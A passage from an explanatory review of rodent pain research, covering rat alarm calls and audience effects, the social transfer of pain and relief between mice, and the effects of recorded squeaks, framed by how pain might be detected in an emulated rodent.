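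Familiarity could matter too. The companions in both cat experiments knew one another, and none of the three experiments compared cage mates with strangers. A stranger might also increase calling by being a threat itself. Brudzynski's *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* describes submissive rats that gave 22-kHz calls as soon as they came face to face with a dominant rat.

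The effect of earlier housing is also still largely unknown. In *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues (2020) found that living alone made rats react more strongly to recorded calls than living in pairs did. Fendt's lone rats came from cages of five or six, and Laine's came from cages of two. These rats were alone only during the test, so their results may not hold for a rat that has lived alone for months or has never met another rat.

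Sex and strain also affect calling. According to *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests of Anxiety*, female rats call more and for longer than males when they meet a cat, but in Laine's experiment more males than females called. Blanchard's groups included females, while the cat-fur study used only males. In *Introduction of gloved hand to cage induces 22-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations*, Hwang, Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2022) found that a gloved hand in the cage made 36% of male Sprague-Dawley rats call but only 13% of male Wistar Han rats. These differences may hide or exaggerate an audience effect, but they do not explain why rats of one strain called more in trios than alone.

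### The evidence on pain

These researchers mainly counted the calls that rats gave while expecting the next shock. Laine and colleagues separately counted the "shock calls" that rats gave at the moment of the shock, which span audible and ultrasonic frequencies. The rats gave these calls while alone in the chamber, and the rats in the squeeze tests also called when alone. A rat in sudden pain therefore does not need another rat present to call. None of these experiments tested whether it would call more or less if a cage mate were watching.

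In the one direct comparison for lasting pain, Yu and colleagues found that rats made about the same number of calls in pairs as alone. This counts against a large audience effect, but the rats made few long 22-kHz calls in either setting, and the cat experiments suggest that long calls are the ones that depend on company.

Mice may have no equivalent of the rat's alarm call to suppress. *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females* reports that mice do not give such cries in situations where a cat makes rats call. A mouse may therefore be silent after a fright because its species lacks the call, and an observer used to rats could easily mistake this silence for calm.

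### Mouse calls that need a partner

Male mice make courtship calls in response to the smell of a female's urine alone, and females call when another female enters their cage. These calls seem to accompany interest in the other mouse, so pain or illness might reduce them. Smith (2019) based a test on this idea in *Female- and Intruder-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalizations as Proxy Indicators for Animal Well-Being*. The experimenter presents the urine or the other female, counts the calls over the next two minutes and compares the count with the same mouse's earlier counts.

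Smith first tested how illness affects calling by injecting mice with lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial toxin that causes inflammation. Before the injection, all 36 females called when a visitor was present, averaging 370 calls in two minutes. An hour after the injection, nearly all the injected mice of both sexes had stopped calling, although most did not yet look ill.

In the second experiment, which concerned pain more directly, Smith performed vasectomies on 13 male mice and gave seven of them buprenorphine, a strong painkiller. Four hours after surgery, the six untreated mice made an average of 59 calls in response to female urine, down from 212 before the operation, and all six called less. Three of the seven treated mice also called less, but their group's average did not change significantly. Movement fell by similar amounts in both groups, so general sluggishness is unlikely to explain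 why the untreated mice called less. The evidence is still weak, because the differences in calling between the groups were not significant, and with so few mice only a very large difference would have been.

The partner also affects the result. Smith dropped 13 of the 38 males because they did not call reliably even before surgery. In the first batch, where the females were nine weeks old, all the males called reliably and averaged 229 calls. In the last batch, where the females were 23 weeks old, four of the ten males did not call reliably, and the other six averaged 85 calls. Smith suspects the females' age was the reason. The smell of a third mouse can also matter. In *What matters to a mouse?*, when a male had limited contact with a female, the scent of an unfamiliar male reduced the share of calls linked to mounting, but the scent of a familiar male did not.

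None of the mice called before the urine or visitor arrived, either in the first experiment or before surgery in the second. A mouse kept without partners or their scent would therefore make no calls for pain to reduce, so its silence would not be a sign of pain. If an emulated mouse behaved the same way, an observer would have to supply at least the smell of another mouse to use this test. After repeated sessions, however, six of Smith's males, out of the 25 that had undergone real or sham surgery, learned to call for a while without the urine, apparently because they expected it to arrive.

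### Pups that call because they are alone

Mouse pups in their first two weeks call when someone takes them from the nest. Zippelius and Schleidt described these calls in 1956 and named them "whistles of loneliness". They saw mothers leave the nest to fetch calling pups but ignore anaesthetised pups, which could not call. Rat pups give similar calls at around 40 kHz. They call more if they were with their mother just before the separation, and from 14 days old they call much less when an adult male is near, according to Brudzynski. An adult male may be dangerous to a pup, so even in pups the effect of company depends on which animal is present.

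Wöhr and Schwarting interpret the calls as a sign of anxiety, mainly because anti-anxiety drugs reduce them. Other researchers argue that the calls are a by-product of how a pup's body copes with cold, since pups lose heat quickly outside the nest. On either view, a pup may call without being in pain.

Adult rats also call after a separation. A rat moved alone to a clean cage gives 50-kHz calls, mostly in the first few minutes, and so does the cage mate left behind. Wöhr and Schwarting doubt that novelty is the cause, because the mate stays in the same cage and the calls do not decline over days of testing. They suggest that the rats are trying to regain contact. An observer who isolates a rat to listen for signs of pain may therefore record calls caused by the isolation.

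### A warning to others or a sign of anxiety?

On the alarm account, rats give 22-kHz calls because the calls warn other rats. On the expression account, the calls come from the caller's own anxiety, whether or not anyone is listening. The two accounts are partly compatible. A baby's cry, for example, comes from its distress, but it also evolved because parents respond to it. The accounts differ on whether a frightened rat should call less when it is alone.

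Kikusui, Nishizawa and colleagues (2003), in *Conditioned fear-related ultrasonic vocalizations are emitted as an emotional response*, tested whether rats can use ultrasonic calls to get something. They put male rats in a shock box over ten days. One group could avoid shocks by calling, and the other could not. If rats could call at will, the first group should have learned to call more. It instead called less than the other group and froze for less time, so the researchers concluded that the calls are an emotional response. The comparison is imperfect because any rat that avoided shocks had less to be anxious about. Even if the calls are involuntary, they may have evolved as a warning.

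The alarm account requires that other rats respond to a frightened companion, and they do. In *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2010) put a rat that had learned to fear shocks into a new chamber with its cage mate. The mate froze, but only if it had been through something unpleasant itself. Disabling a part of the mate's brain that relays sound stopped this response, so the mate was reacting to what it heard. A warning that only experienced rats heed would still be useful in the wild, where few adults are as sheltered as laboratory rats.

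The cat-fur experiment is the hardest to explain with a pure expression account. Company usually calms rats, and 50-kHz calls returned sooner in trios, which suggests that it did so here. If 22-kHz calls simply reflected anxiety, rats in trios should have made fewer of them, but they made more. Fear could have spread from rat to rat, or the 50-kHz calls could have returned sooner because the rats had companions to call to rather than because they were calmer. Still, the simpler explanation is that the presence of listeners affected how much the rats called.

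Lone rats called in both Fendt's and Laine's experiments, which rules out a strict alarm account in which rats call only when they have an audience. Most plausibly, anxiety starts the calls, and an audience increases them under some threats, especially predators. If so, a lone rat's 22-kHz call is good evidence that it is anxious, but its silence is weaker evidence of calm than the silence of a rat in company.

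How strongly a lone rat's silence counts as evidence depends on the threat. Lone rats gave no 22-kHz calls when they smelled only water or heard Laine's tones without shocks. One in 13 males stayed silent after the strongest shocks, so silence is about 0.08 times as likely after those shocks as without them. Silence is therefore strong evidence that a male has not had such shocks. The ratio for lion urine is 0.79, so silence is poor evidence that a rat has not smelled it. The ratio for lasting pain, from Yu's lone rats, is 0.91, so silence is also poor evidence that a rat is not in lasting pain.

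## Can one animal's pain be measured in its cage mate?

Researchers can, to some extent, measure one animal's pain in its cage mate. After an hour with a mouse whose paw is inflamed, a healthy mouse usually pulls its own paws away from a lighter touch than before. Researchers can test for this social transfer of pain even if the injured mouse makes no sound. But about three in ten companions do not react, and those that do can stay sensitive after the injured mouse has recovered.

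### Mice that watched a cage mate writhe

Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006), in *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*, injected dilute acetic acid into the abdomens of mice, which makes them writhe. Each injected mouse was in a clear plastic cylinder, either alone, with an uninjected mouse, or with a mouse that had received the same injection. Mice writhed more beside another writhing mouse than alone, but only if the two were cage mates, and the effect took two to three weeks of living together to appear. Cage mates also writhed at the same moments more often than strangers did.

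Strangers could have the opposite effect. Males with an uninjected stranger writhed less than males on their own, perhaps because the stranger distracted them or stress dulled the pain.

All these mice had pain of their own, so the companion only changed how strongly they showed it. In a further experiment, only one mouse of each pair received the acid. Every five minutes for half an hour, the team measured how quickly both mice pulled their paws away from heat. The uninjected mice became more sensitive to the heat, by about as much as the injected ones. Mice that watched a stranger writhe did not become more sensitive.

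The more one mouse writhed, the faster its cage mate tended to pull away. The correlation was 0.40, so writhing accounted for about 16% of the variation in how fast the cage mate pulled away. A researcher who tested only the cage mate could have made only a rough guess at how much the first mouse was writhing.

### Mice that shared only a room

Ten years later, Monique Smith found by accident that mice don't have to share a cage for this to happen. As a graduate student, she was using pain sensitivity to measure alcohol withdrawal in mice when she noticed that the control mice, which drank only water, had become sensitive too. In Sukel's *I Feel Your Pain* (2021), she recalls suspecting that the control mice had somehow got into the alcohol.

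Smith, Hostetler and colleagues (2016) then studied the effect deliberately in *Social transfer of pain in mice*. Each mouse lived alone in a wire-topped cage, 5 to 15 centimetres from the next cage. Some rooms held both treated mice and untreated bystanders, while others held only controls. An experimenter pressed plastic fibres of graded stiffness (von Frey hairs) against the sole of a hind paw to find the force at which the mouse withdrew the paw half the time.

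The first treatment was an injection of complete Freund's adjuvant, which left the injected paw inflamed and sensitive for two weeks. Bystanders in the same room, whose paws had received only saline, were also sensitive for the two weeks, though less severely. Mice that received saline in a separate room soon recovered. The second treatment was morphine withdrawal, and the bystanders became about as sensitive as the mice in withdrawal.

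In the third experiment, mice could drink alcohol for most of the week and then had only water for a day. After three of these withdrawals, the force needed to make them pull back a paw had fallen by 68%. It had fallen by 62% in the water-drinking bystanders and had not changed in water drinkers in another room. Female bystanders became more sensitive than the females in withdrawal.

The alcohol experiments give the clearest evidence, because nobody had injected the bystanders' paws. Mice that could drink without interruption did not become sensitive, and neither did their neighbours, so the smell of alcohol was not the cause. Bystanders were also sensitive to more than touch. They flicked their tails out of hot water sooner than controls, and licked the paw for longer after a formalin injection.

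To find out how the effect spread across a room, Smith and her colleagues took soiled bedding from the cages of mice in withdrawal and their bystanders. They put it in empty cages in a room with eight mice that had met neither group. Within 24 hours, the eight mice became sensitive. Bedding from untreated mice had no effect on 16 other mice. Because the team mixed the bedding from both groups, they could not tell whether the smell came from the mice in withdrawal, the bystanders or both. If bystanders also produce the smell, sensitivity could spread to mice that have never been near an animal in pain.

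Stress can also make an animal more sensitive to pain, so the team looked for signs of it. Bystanders spent as much time as controls on the exposed arms of a raised maze, which anxious mice avoid. Their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone and their startle at loud tones were normal. Neither diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, nor a drug that blocks corticosterone made their paws less sensitive. But the team ran most of these tests after the bystanders had become sensitive, and Smith and colleagues accept that stress could have started the change.

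The experiments were also only partly blinded. The person who tested the paws did not know how each mouse within a room had been treated, but the blinding did not cover the most important comparison, which was between rooms. The result therefore needed confirmation from other laboratories.

### The one-hour procedure

Smith later joined Robert Malenka's laboratory at Stanford University, where the team developed a faster test and published it in 2021. The procedure has five steps:

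1. Two mice live together until they are familiar with each other.
2. A researcher uses von Frey hairs to measure how much force makes the future bystander withdraw each hind paw.
3. The researcher injects complete Freund's adjuvant into one hind paw of the other mouse.
4. The two mice spend an hour together.
5. The researcher tests the bystander's hind paws again and compares the results with the first measurements.

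Control pairs go through the same steps without the painful injection. According to Sukel, the bystanders in Malenka's laboratory stayed sensitive for about four hours. The bystander was sensitive in both hind paws, although its injured cage mate had only one sore paw, so it was not simply copying the injury.

Han, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Midbrain glutamatergic circuit mechanism of resilience to socially transferred allodynia*, repeated the procedure in China with 209 male bystanders and 111 controls. The effect lasted at least six hours and was gone after 24. In about 70% of the bystanders, the force needed to provoke a response fell to three-quarters of its earlier value or less, while the other 30% responded much like controls. Two hours of contact did not raise the proportion affected. Females divided similarly.

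These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a bystander's failure to react counts as evidence against pain in its cage mate. If 30% of bystanders fail to react to a cage mate in pain, the likelihood ratio for no reaction is at least 0.30, and a little higher if some bystanders become sensitive for other reasons. With a ratio of 0.30, an observer who started with even odds that the first mouse was in pain would lower that probability to about 23%. This is much stronger evidence than the absence of long 22-kHz calls, for which the ratio in Yu's rats was 0.91. But Han's figures come from a single kind of injury, and milder pain might affect fewer bystanders.

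Testing the same bystander twice adds little, because 90% of Han's mice gave the same result a week or two later. Choosing a bystander that has reacted before would be better. The mice that did not react had groomed and approached their injured cage mates as much as the others had, but they had more activity in a group of neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. When the researchers artificially activated these neurons before the hour of contact, the share of bystanders that became sensitive fell from 71% to 17%.

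A bystander's early life also affects how readily it picks up a cage mate's pain. *Dysfunction of the paraventricular thalamus–prelimbic cortex circuit underlies maternal separation–induced deficits* (2025) reports that mice separated from their mothers as pups were less likely to do so. Extending the contact from 30 minutes to an hour produced some sensitivity, but less than in ordinary mice. The separated mice were no more anxious and no less sociable than others, so a researcher could not have identified them by watching their behavior.

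Contact may also change the pain the researcher is trying to measure. *Behavioral outcomes in the bystander and demonstrator male mice* (Sha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 minutes of contact was enough to sensitise the bystander, and that longer contact made the effect last longer. But after 24 hours together, the injured mouse's paw had become less sensitive if its companion was one of the bystanders that reacted, and not otherwise. A short test avoids this problem, although a vet might prefer longer contact because it may relieve the injured mouse's pain.

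### Smell or sight?

The bedding experiment showed that smell could transfer the sensitivity of mice in alcohol withdrawal. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested whether smell could also transfer sensitivity caused by inflammation in *CFA‐treated mice induce hyperalgesia in healthy mice via an olfactory mechanism* (2023). Some mice spent an hour with an inflamed mouse of the same sex, and others with only the bedding of inflamed mice. Both groups became sensitive to touch for three hours. When the team destroyed the lining of the nose that detects smells, neither the bedding nor the inflamed mice had any effect.

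The team analysed the air given off by the bedding and found that inflamed mice released a larger number of compounds associated with disease. No one has yet identified which compound or mixture makes other mice sensitive. This would make it hard to use a second emulated mouse as a bystander, because its builders could not add an unidentified smell to the simulated world.

By contrast, Langford and colleagues had found that mice that could not smell or could not hear still writhed more beside a writhing cage mate, but that an opaque barrier eliminated the effect. The two results are compatible if sight changes how strongly a mouse shows its own pain while smell makes an uninjured mouse more sensitive. Langford's barrier experiment measured only writhing, so it doesn't show how the uninjured mice in the heat experiment became sensitive. Sound may also contribute, since *Pain-stimulated ultrasound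 vocalizations and their impact on pain response in mice* reports that the ultrasonic part of mouse squeaks can increase other mice's sensitivity.

In rats, the injured animal's visible behavior seems to matter more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain*, put healthy male rats with injured cage mates for 30 minutes. The healthy rats became sensitive in both hind paws if their cage mates had just received bee venom or formalin, which cause obvious flinching and licking. They did not change if the injury came from a fresh injection of complete Freund's adjuvant, which causes little visible reaction at first.

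Li and colleagues conclude that pain passes to a companion during a short meeting only if the companion can see it. The adjuvant result alone would not show this, because inflammation takes time to develop and the injected rat may not have hurt much yet. But companions also failed to react to a rat injected with bee venom two hours earlier. That rat had stopped flinching, although the injected paw is normally still sensitive to touch at that point.

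| Injured animal | Contact | Bystander's sensitivity to touch |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse with adjuvant (Malenka's team) | 1 hour | Raised for about 4 hours |
| Mouse with adjuvant (Han and colleagues) | 1 hour | Raised for at least 6 hours, normal by 24 |
| Mouse with adjuvant (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 hour with the mouse or its bedding | Raised for 3 hours |
| Rat just injected with bee venom or formalin (Li and colleagues) | 30 minutes | Raised for 4 to 5 hours |
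| Rat just injected with adjuvant (same team) | 30 minutes | No change |
| Rat injected with bee venom 2 hours earlier (same team) | 30 minutes | No change |

A half-hour test in rats could therefore miss the quiet, lasting pain that is hardest to detect in other ways. Longer contact may solve this. Li's healthy rats did become sensitive when they lived for two weeks with a cage mate that had an inflamed paw or a damaged nerve. *Behavioral Voluntary and Social Bioassays* describes a similar result with bone cancer, in which healthy rats of both sexes became sensitive to touch, but not to heat, after living with a rat that had a tumour. Zhang's mice also reacted only to touch in a 15-day version of the experiment, so a researcher who tested only with heat might wrongly conclude that the healthy animals were unaffected.

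Gioiosa, Chiarotti and colleagues (2009), in *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved*, found that male mice injected with formalin reacted less when they could see a companion in pain, whereas some other experiments with pairs found increased sensitivity. The mice began as strangers in a cage divided into two territories by wire mesh, so they may have treated each other more as rivals than as cage mates. The effect appeared in pairs where both mice were in pain, so it conflicts with Langford's writhing experiment but not directly with the experiments on uninjured bystanders.

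### The transfer of relief

Malenka's team also tested whether pain relief could pass between mice. They injected both mice in a pair with complete Freund's adjuvant, which made a paw sore, and gave only one of them morphine. After the two spent time together, the mouse without morphine was less sensitive too. Smith told Sukel that this mouse's relief looked as strong as the relief from morphine itself. When neither inflamed mouse received morphine, spending time together had no effect, according to Science News' *Mice may ‘catch’ each other’s pain — and pain relief*.

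A cage mate's state can raise or lower a mouse's sensitivity to pain. An injured mouse is a poor choice of bystander, and treating one mouse in a cage may make an untreated one seem to need less help. The untreated mouse may really be in less pain, so this is not necessarily a measurement error.

### The pathways in the brain

Much of the research on the bystander's brain concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region active in people both when they are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. In *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia*, Smith, Walcott and colleagues (2017) found that this region and the insula, another area involved in pain, were more active in bystanders. Suppressing the anterior cingulate removed the extra sensitivity to pain in both the bystanders and the mice in withdrawal, which suggests that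 the two states partly share a mechanism.

In the 2021 study, Malenka's team used light to switch off neurons in the anterior cingulate while the mice were together. The bystanders then didn't become sensitive, but the injured mice stayed as sensitive as before. The transfer of both pain and relief depended on the connection from the anterior cingulate to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation. Blocking this connection during the hour of contact weakened the transfer of pain, and stimulating it made the bystanders' sensitivity last for days instead of hours.

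Mice froze when they watched another mouse receive shocks. This fear response required a different connection, from the anterior cingulate to the basolateral amygdala, and blocking the connection to the nucleus accumbens did not affect it. The result supports the earlier evidence that bystanders' sensitivity is not a by-product of fear. But it does not explain how one pathway can make a mouse both more and less sensitive, a question that Alexandra Klein and Nadine Gogolla raised in a commentary on the study. They suggest that the pathway may reach different types of cell in the nucleus accumbens.

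In rats, the change may reach the nerves that serve the paw. *The Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine System Mediates Empathy for Pain* links the effect to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region. Li and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the observer releases more noradrenaline into its blood, and its sensory neurons then carry more of a receptor involved in pain.

### What a sensitive bystander shows about the injured animal

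A bystander's sensitivity is only indirect evidence of its cage mate's pain. The injured animal has to give off a smell or behave in a way that the bystander notices, and the bystander has to be an animal that reacts to such cues. The bystander might also be responding to illness rather than pain, especially since the compounds in the bedding in Zhang's study were typical of disease.

Three findings suggest that illness isn't the whole explanation. Mice in alcohol withdrawal had no inflamed paw, but their neighbours still became sensitive. In Li's study, rats reacted less to a cage mate with bee venom in its paw if lidocaine had numbed the paw. An inflamed mouse on morphine made its companion less sensitive, although its paw was still inflamed. A more direct test would be to give inflamed mice a painkiller and see whether their bedding still sensitised others.

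The size and timing of the bystander's response are less informative. In the inflammation experiment, bystanders were less sensitive than the injured mice, but in the alcohol experiment, female bystanders were more sensitive than the mice in withdrawal. When Smith and colleagues let the mice in withdrawal drink alcohol again, the mice's paw sensitivity returned to normal within four hours. Bystanders tested at the same time were still sensitive, so an observer relying on them would have concluded that the first mice were still in pain.

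Housing can also produce a false positive. In the same laboratory, mice that lived alone for four to five weeks became more sensitive to touch, even though they had no neighbour in pain. A bystander's result therefore means little without controls that have lived in the same conditions for as long. Those controls also need a separate room, because nearby animals in pain may make them more sensitive too. Smith and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the sensitivity caused by alcohol withdrawal in ordinary drinking experiments because they kept their controls in the same room as the withdrawing animals.

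### Is the bystander in pain?

The same test may be more direct evidence about the bystander. But withdrawing a paw is a reflex. *Pain: Behavioural expression and response in an evolutionary framework* reports the criticism that such tests, like the squeeze tests on rats, show hypersensitivity rather than pain.

Some of the evidence goes beyond reflexes. In the 2021 study, bystanders preferred a floor at room temperature to a warm one, as injured mice did, while controls had no preference. The bystanders chose where to stand, so the warmth had probably become unpleasant to them. *Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain and Anxiety Like Behaviors Are Altered* reports that watching a cage mate in pain changed how rats responded in a test of place aversion, in which animals learn to avoid a place they associate with something unpleasant. Unlike Smith's mice, these rats also behaved more anxiously,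 so their aversion may have come partly from anxiety.

Malenka's team also found that an unfamiliar mouse spent longer sniffing a bystander than a control mouse. They took this as a sign that the bystander's emotional state had changed. This is weaker evidence than the choice of floor, because a bystander that has just spent an hour with an injured cage mate may carry that mouse's smell on its fur.

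Touch and warmth probably become more unpleasant for a bystander. It is much less certain that the bystander is in pain the rest of the time. A laboratory that uses bystanders to monitor injured animals should still consider that it may be making a second animal suffer.

### Empathy, contagion or alarm?

Researchers disagree about what to call this effect, partly because they use the word "empathy" differently. In the strong sense, empathy requires some understanding that another individual is suffering. In emotional contagion, an animal takes on another's state without needing to understand it, as when one crying baby sets off the next. A sensory alarm response doesn't require shared feelings. A smell could make a mouse's nerves more sensitive, just as the smell of smoke makes a person alert.

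Malenka calls the effect a "primitive form of empathy". Langford and colleagues use the word "empathy" in their title, following a theory that counts emotional contagion as a simple kind of empathy. They add that their results do not necessarily indicate sympathy, altruism or conscious thought about the other mouse. In Ganguli's *Mice show evidence of empathy*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp said that the evidence would be truly compelling if the effect in mice depended on the same brain mechanisms as human empathy. The later work on the anterior cingulate partly meets his condition, but the region has many functions, and two species can use it for different purposes.

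The bedding experiments favour the alarm account, since the mice became sensitive with no injured animal to empathise with. Strangers were also as susceptible as familiar mice in the alcohol experiments, whereas familiarity was essential in Langford's. And when Smith and colleagues gave formalin to groups of sensitive mice, the mice did not lick their paws in time with one another, though they would be expected to if each was responding to what it saw its neighbours do. In a conference abstract (*Symposia Abstracts*), Andrey Ryabinin, who led the 2016 study, reports that mice find the smell associated with this sensitivity aversive, and that pain also transfers between prairie voles, which have a different social structure from mice.

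However, a simple alarm does not easily explain relief. The smell of danger could make an inflamed mouse more sensitive, but there is no obvious reason why being with a mouse on morphine would make it less sensitive than before they met. An alarm would probably also cause fear, but Smith's bystanders showed no sign of anxiety.

Studies of less sociable mice also suggest that pain and fear spread separately. *Altered nociceptive behavior and emotional contagion of pain in mouse models* compared ordinary mice with two kinds used in autism research. Ordinary mice reacted more strongly to formalin beside a cage mate, but the other two kinds did not. Yet earlier studies had found that one of them, the BTBR strain, picks up fear normally.

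The disagreement may persist because the experiments have studied two different effects. Emotional contagion explains well why cage mates writhe together and react only to animals they know, while an alarm response better explains why mice become sensitive to the bedding of animals they have never met. None of the results requires empathy in the strong sense. A bystander could therefore help reveal another animal's pain without understanding that the other animal was suffering.

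## Can recordings or robots stand in for a companion?

Recordings and robots can partly stand in for a companion. Rats that have felt electric shocks freeze when a loudspeaker plays another rat's squeaks, and rats run towards recordings of friendly calls. But mice have shown little visible reaction to videos of other mice in pain, and a recording stays the same whatever the animal does.

An emulated mouse may have only artificial company. Nobody can test such company on an emulated mammal yet, so the best evidence comes from experiments on living rodents. In these, researchers replaced a live companion with one of its features, such as its voice, image, moving body or smell (from soiled bedding).

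### Four hours of ultrasound from a pinched mouse

In *Pain-stimulated ultrasound vocalizations and their impact on pain response in mice*, Kasai and colleagues tested the effect of sound alone. They restrained a mouse, pinched its tail with a clip and recorded its cries. They then removed all sound below 20 kHz, including the base pitch of the squeak, and played the rest to other mice at 80 decibels for four hours. These mice were in a soundproof box and could not see or smell the pinched mouse.

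The next day, the listeners pulled their paws away from a lighter touch than before. They were still sensitive on the third day but had returned to normal by the seventh. By comparison, an hour with an injured cage mate makes a mouse sensitive for only a few hours.

The recording also affected mice that were already in pain. Mice with an inflamed paw normally recovered within two weeks, but those that heard the recording on the sixth day were still sensitive on day 21. The painkiller loxoprofen worked less well in them.

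These results suggest that the sound affected the mice, but not that they recognised it as another mouse's pain. Each group had only six mice. The paper describes no sound played to the control group, so four hours of any loud ultrasound might have had the same effect. Kasai and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated noise worsened inflammatory pain in rats, and they call for a comparison with plain tones. They also found more activity in inflammation-related genes in the listeners' brains, which would fit ordinary stress and a social transfer of pain equally well.

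An earlier experiment on rats shows why a control sound matters. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, researchers played some rats 22-kHz calls recorded while one rat of a pair received shocks. Other rats heard the same recordings lowered to about 3 kHz, with the same timing and loudness. Both sounds made rats freeze, but the real calls had no more effect than the lowered ones, even on rats that had been shocked themselves. Without the lowered version, the researchers might have concluded that the calls spread fear.

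In a pilot test, the same team then played rats the full soundtrack, including the sounds people can hear. Rats that had felt shocks froze more than rats that had not. Something in the soundtrack other than the ultrasonic calls may therefore have frightened them.

### Pain squeaks played to rats

Recorded squeaks were an obvious candidate to stand in for a companion. In *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023) recorded squeaks from three rats during shocks and made a "phase-scrambled" version of each squeak as a control. A computer splits the squeak into its component frequencies, shifts each one in time by a random amount and adds them back together. The result has the same mix of pitches but loses the squeak's pattern over time.

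The main experiment used 24 male rats. Nineteen received four one-second shocks, and the other five received none. Three days later, each rat sat in the dark in a different chamber while a loudspeaker in the next compartment played five sounds over 12 minutes. Ten of the shocked rats and all five unshocked rats heard squeaks, while the other nine shocked rats heard the scrambled versions. The researchers also put bedding from a calm, unfamiliar male beside the loudspeaker so that the smell would suggest another rat was there.

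The shocked rats that heard squeaks froze 57% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same schedule, rats that watched a live rat receive five shocks froze 70% of the time. Five squeaks and some used bedding produced about four-fifths as much freezing as a live rat in distress, although different experimenters ran the two studies. The unshocked rats froze much less and gave no 22-kHz calls.

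Scrambled squeaks made shocked rats freeze about as much as real ones did, but the rats gave 22-kHz calls almost exclusively in response to the real squeaks. Packheiser and colleagues speculate that the scrambled sounds were alarming but gave a rat less reason to think that another rat was nearby to warn. If they are right, real squeaks from a loudspeaker both frightened the rats and gave them an apparent audience. The groups were small, but of these playback experiments, this one comes closest to showing an audience effect with an artificial companion.

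### Auto-conditioning and the listener's past

One explanation for the effect of earlier shocks is auto-conditioning, in which an animal learns to link its own calls with its own fear. A rat squeaks within a twentieth of a second of a shock, so it hears itself while the shock still hurts. All 19 shocked rats squeaked at every shock, and the ten whose sounds the team analysed in detail did not squeak at other times. A rat could therefore learn to link squeaks with pain, and another rat's squeak would then frighten it.

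The main alternative to auto-conditioning is sensitization, in which a shock makes a rat jumpy about sounds in general, including sounds it did not hear during the shock. The freezing in response to scrambled squeaks fits sensitization, while the 22-kHz calls in response to real squeaks fit auto-conditioning better.

Packheiser's team tried twice to separate the two explanations. They first replaced the shocks with a laser that heats the paw, which makes a rat pull the paw away but not squeak. They divided 80 rats into four groups, which received painful pulses with recorded squeaks, the pulses alone, the squeaks alone, or neither. Three days later, all four groups reacted mildly to squeaks, with no clear difference.

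The second attempt used shocks so weak that rats seldom squeaked. The team played squeaks to ten rats during the shocks and to another ten midway between shocks. Again, the groups later reacted alike. Both attempts probably failed because pain too mild to make a rat squeak was also too mild to leave a lasting fear. Packheiser and colleagues suggest temporarily deafening rats during strong shocks instead, so that they squeak but cannot hear themselves.

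Evidence also comes from other sounds. A rat that has been shocked may freeze when it hears another rat stop moving, but only if it froze during its own shocks. Rats that researchers prevented from freezing during the shocks did not later fear the silence. This is good evidence for auto-conditioning, because both groups had felt the shocks but only one had learned what freezing sounds like.

The evidence is mixed on whether rats learn to fear 22-kHz calls by hearing their own, which is called auto-conditioning. According to Packheiser, Kim and colleagues disabled the sound-relaying part of rats' brains during their first shocks, and the rats later responded less to these calls. Another group cut a nerve to the larynx, after which only five of 16 rats gave 22-kHz calls during shocks, compared with 12 of 15 that had sham surgery. The rats with the cut nerve still reacted normally to recorded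 calls later, which counts against auto-conditioning. However, they could still squeak, so the experiment leaves open whether rats learn to fear squeaks by hearing their own.

*Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* argues for a third possibility, that rats learn what 22-kHz calls mean by hearing other rats' calls and not their own, probably beginning in infancy. If so, a rat that grew up without other rats might not understand an alarm call even if it had been badly hurt.

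In all three explanations, the listener's past matters. An emulated rat might therefore ignore a recorded squeak because the scanned rat had never been hurt, or because the builders failed to recover the synaptic strengths that store memories of being hurt. Neither case would show that the emulation was incapable of fear or pain. The emulation also could not learn later by auto-conditioning if its builders never connected its simulated ears to its own voice.

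### How rats respond to recorded ultrasonic calls

Recorded ultrasonic calls often have subtler effects than squeaks, but some of these effects can be detected in the heartbeat. Olszyński and colleagues put 61 rats, one at a time, in a cage like their home cage and played ten-second sets of 50-kHz and 22-kHz calls. They also played artificial tones that matched the pitch and timing of the calls.

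During the recorded 50-kHz calls, the rats moved faster and called back, and their heart rate then rose. They averaged 60 to 78 calls over two minutes, depending on how they were housed. The recorded 22-kHz alarm calls slowed their movement and, for a few seconds, their heart rate. The rats made about 20 calls over the next two minutes, nearly all of them at 50 kHz. Only three rats answered the alarm with long 22-kHz calls, five in total.

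The artificial tones had nearly the same effects as the real calls, though the effects of the real calls were sometimes stronger. A loudspeaker may therefore need to reproduce only a few features of a call to get a response, but pitch alone is probably not enough. In a later experiment, Olszyński and colleagues played long 44-kHz calls. These overlap in pitch with friendly 50-kHz calls, but they lowered the listeners' heart rate, as 22-kHz calls do.

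About half of the 61 rats lived alone and the rest lived in pairs. The rats that lived alone tended to call more and have faster heartbeats, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. After recorded 50-kHz calls, for example, the rats that lived alone averaged 78 calls and the paired rats 60, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that isolation makes rats more responsive to recordings.

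Earlier shocks had a clearer effect. In *Increased Vocalization of Rats in Response to Ultrasonic Playback* (2021), Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues gave rats one, six or ten shocks and played them the same kinds of sound a day later. Compared with unshocked rats, the shocked rats called more, ran faster during the friendly 50-kHz sounds and slowed down more after the 22-kHz alarms. The researchers interpret the extra calling as a sign of hypervigilance, or being constantly on guard. Because the shocks strengthened reactions to both kinds of sound, sensitization explains this result better than auto-conditioning does.

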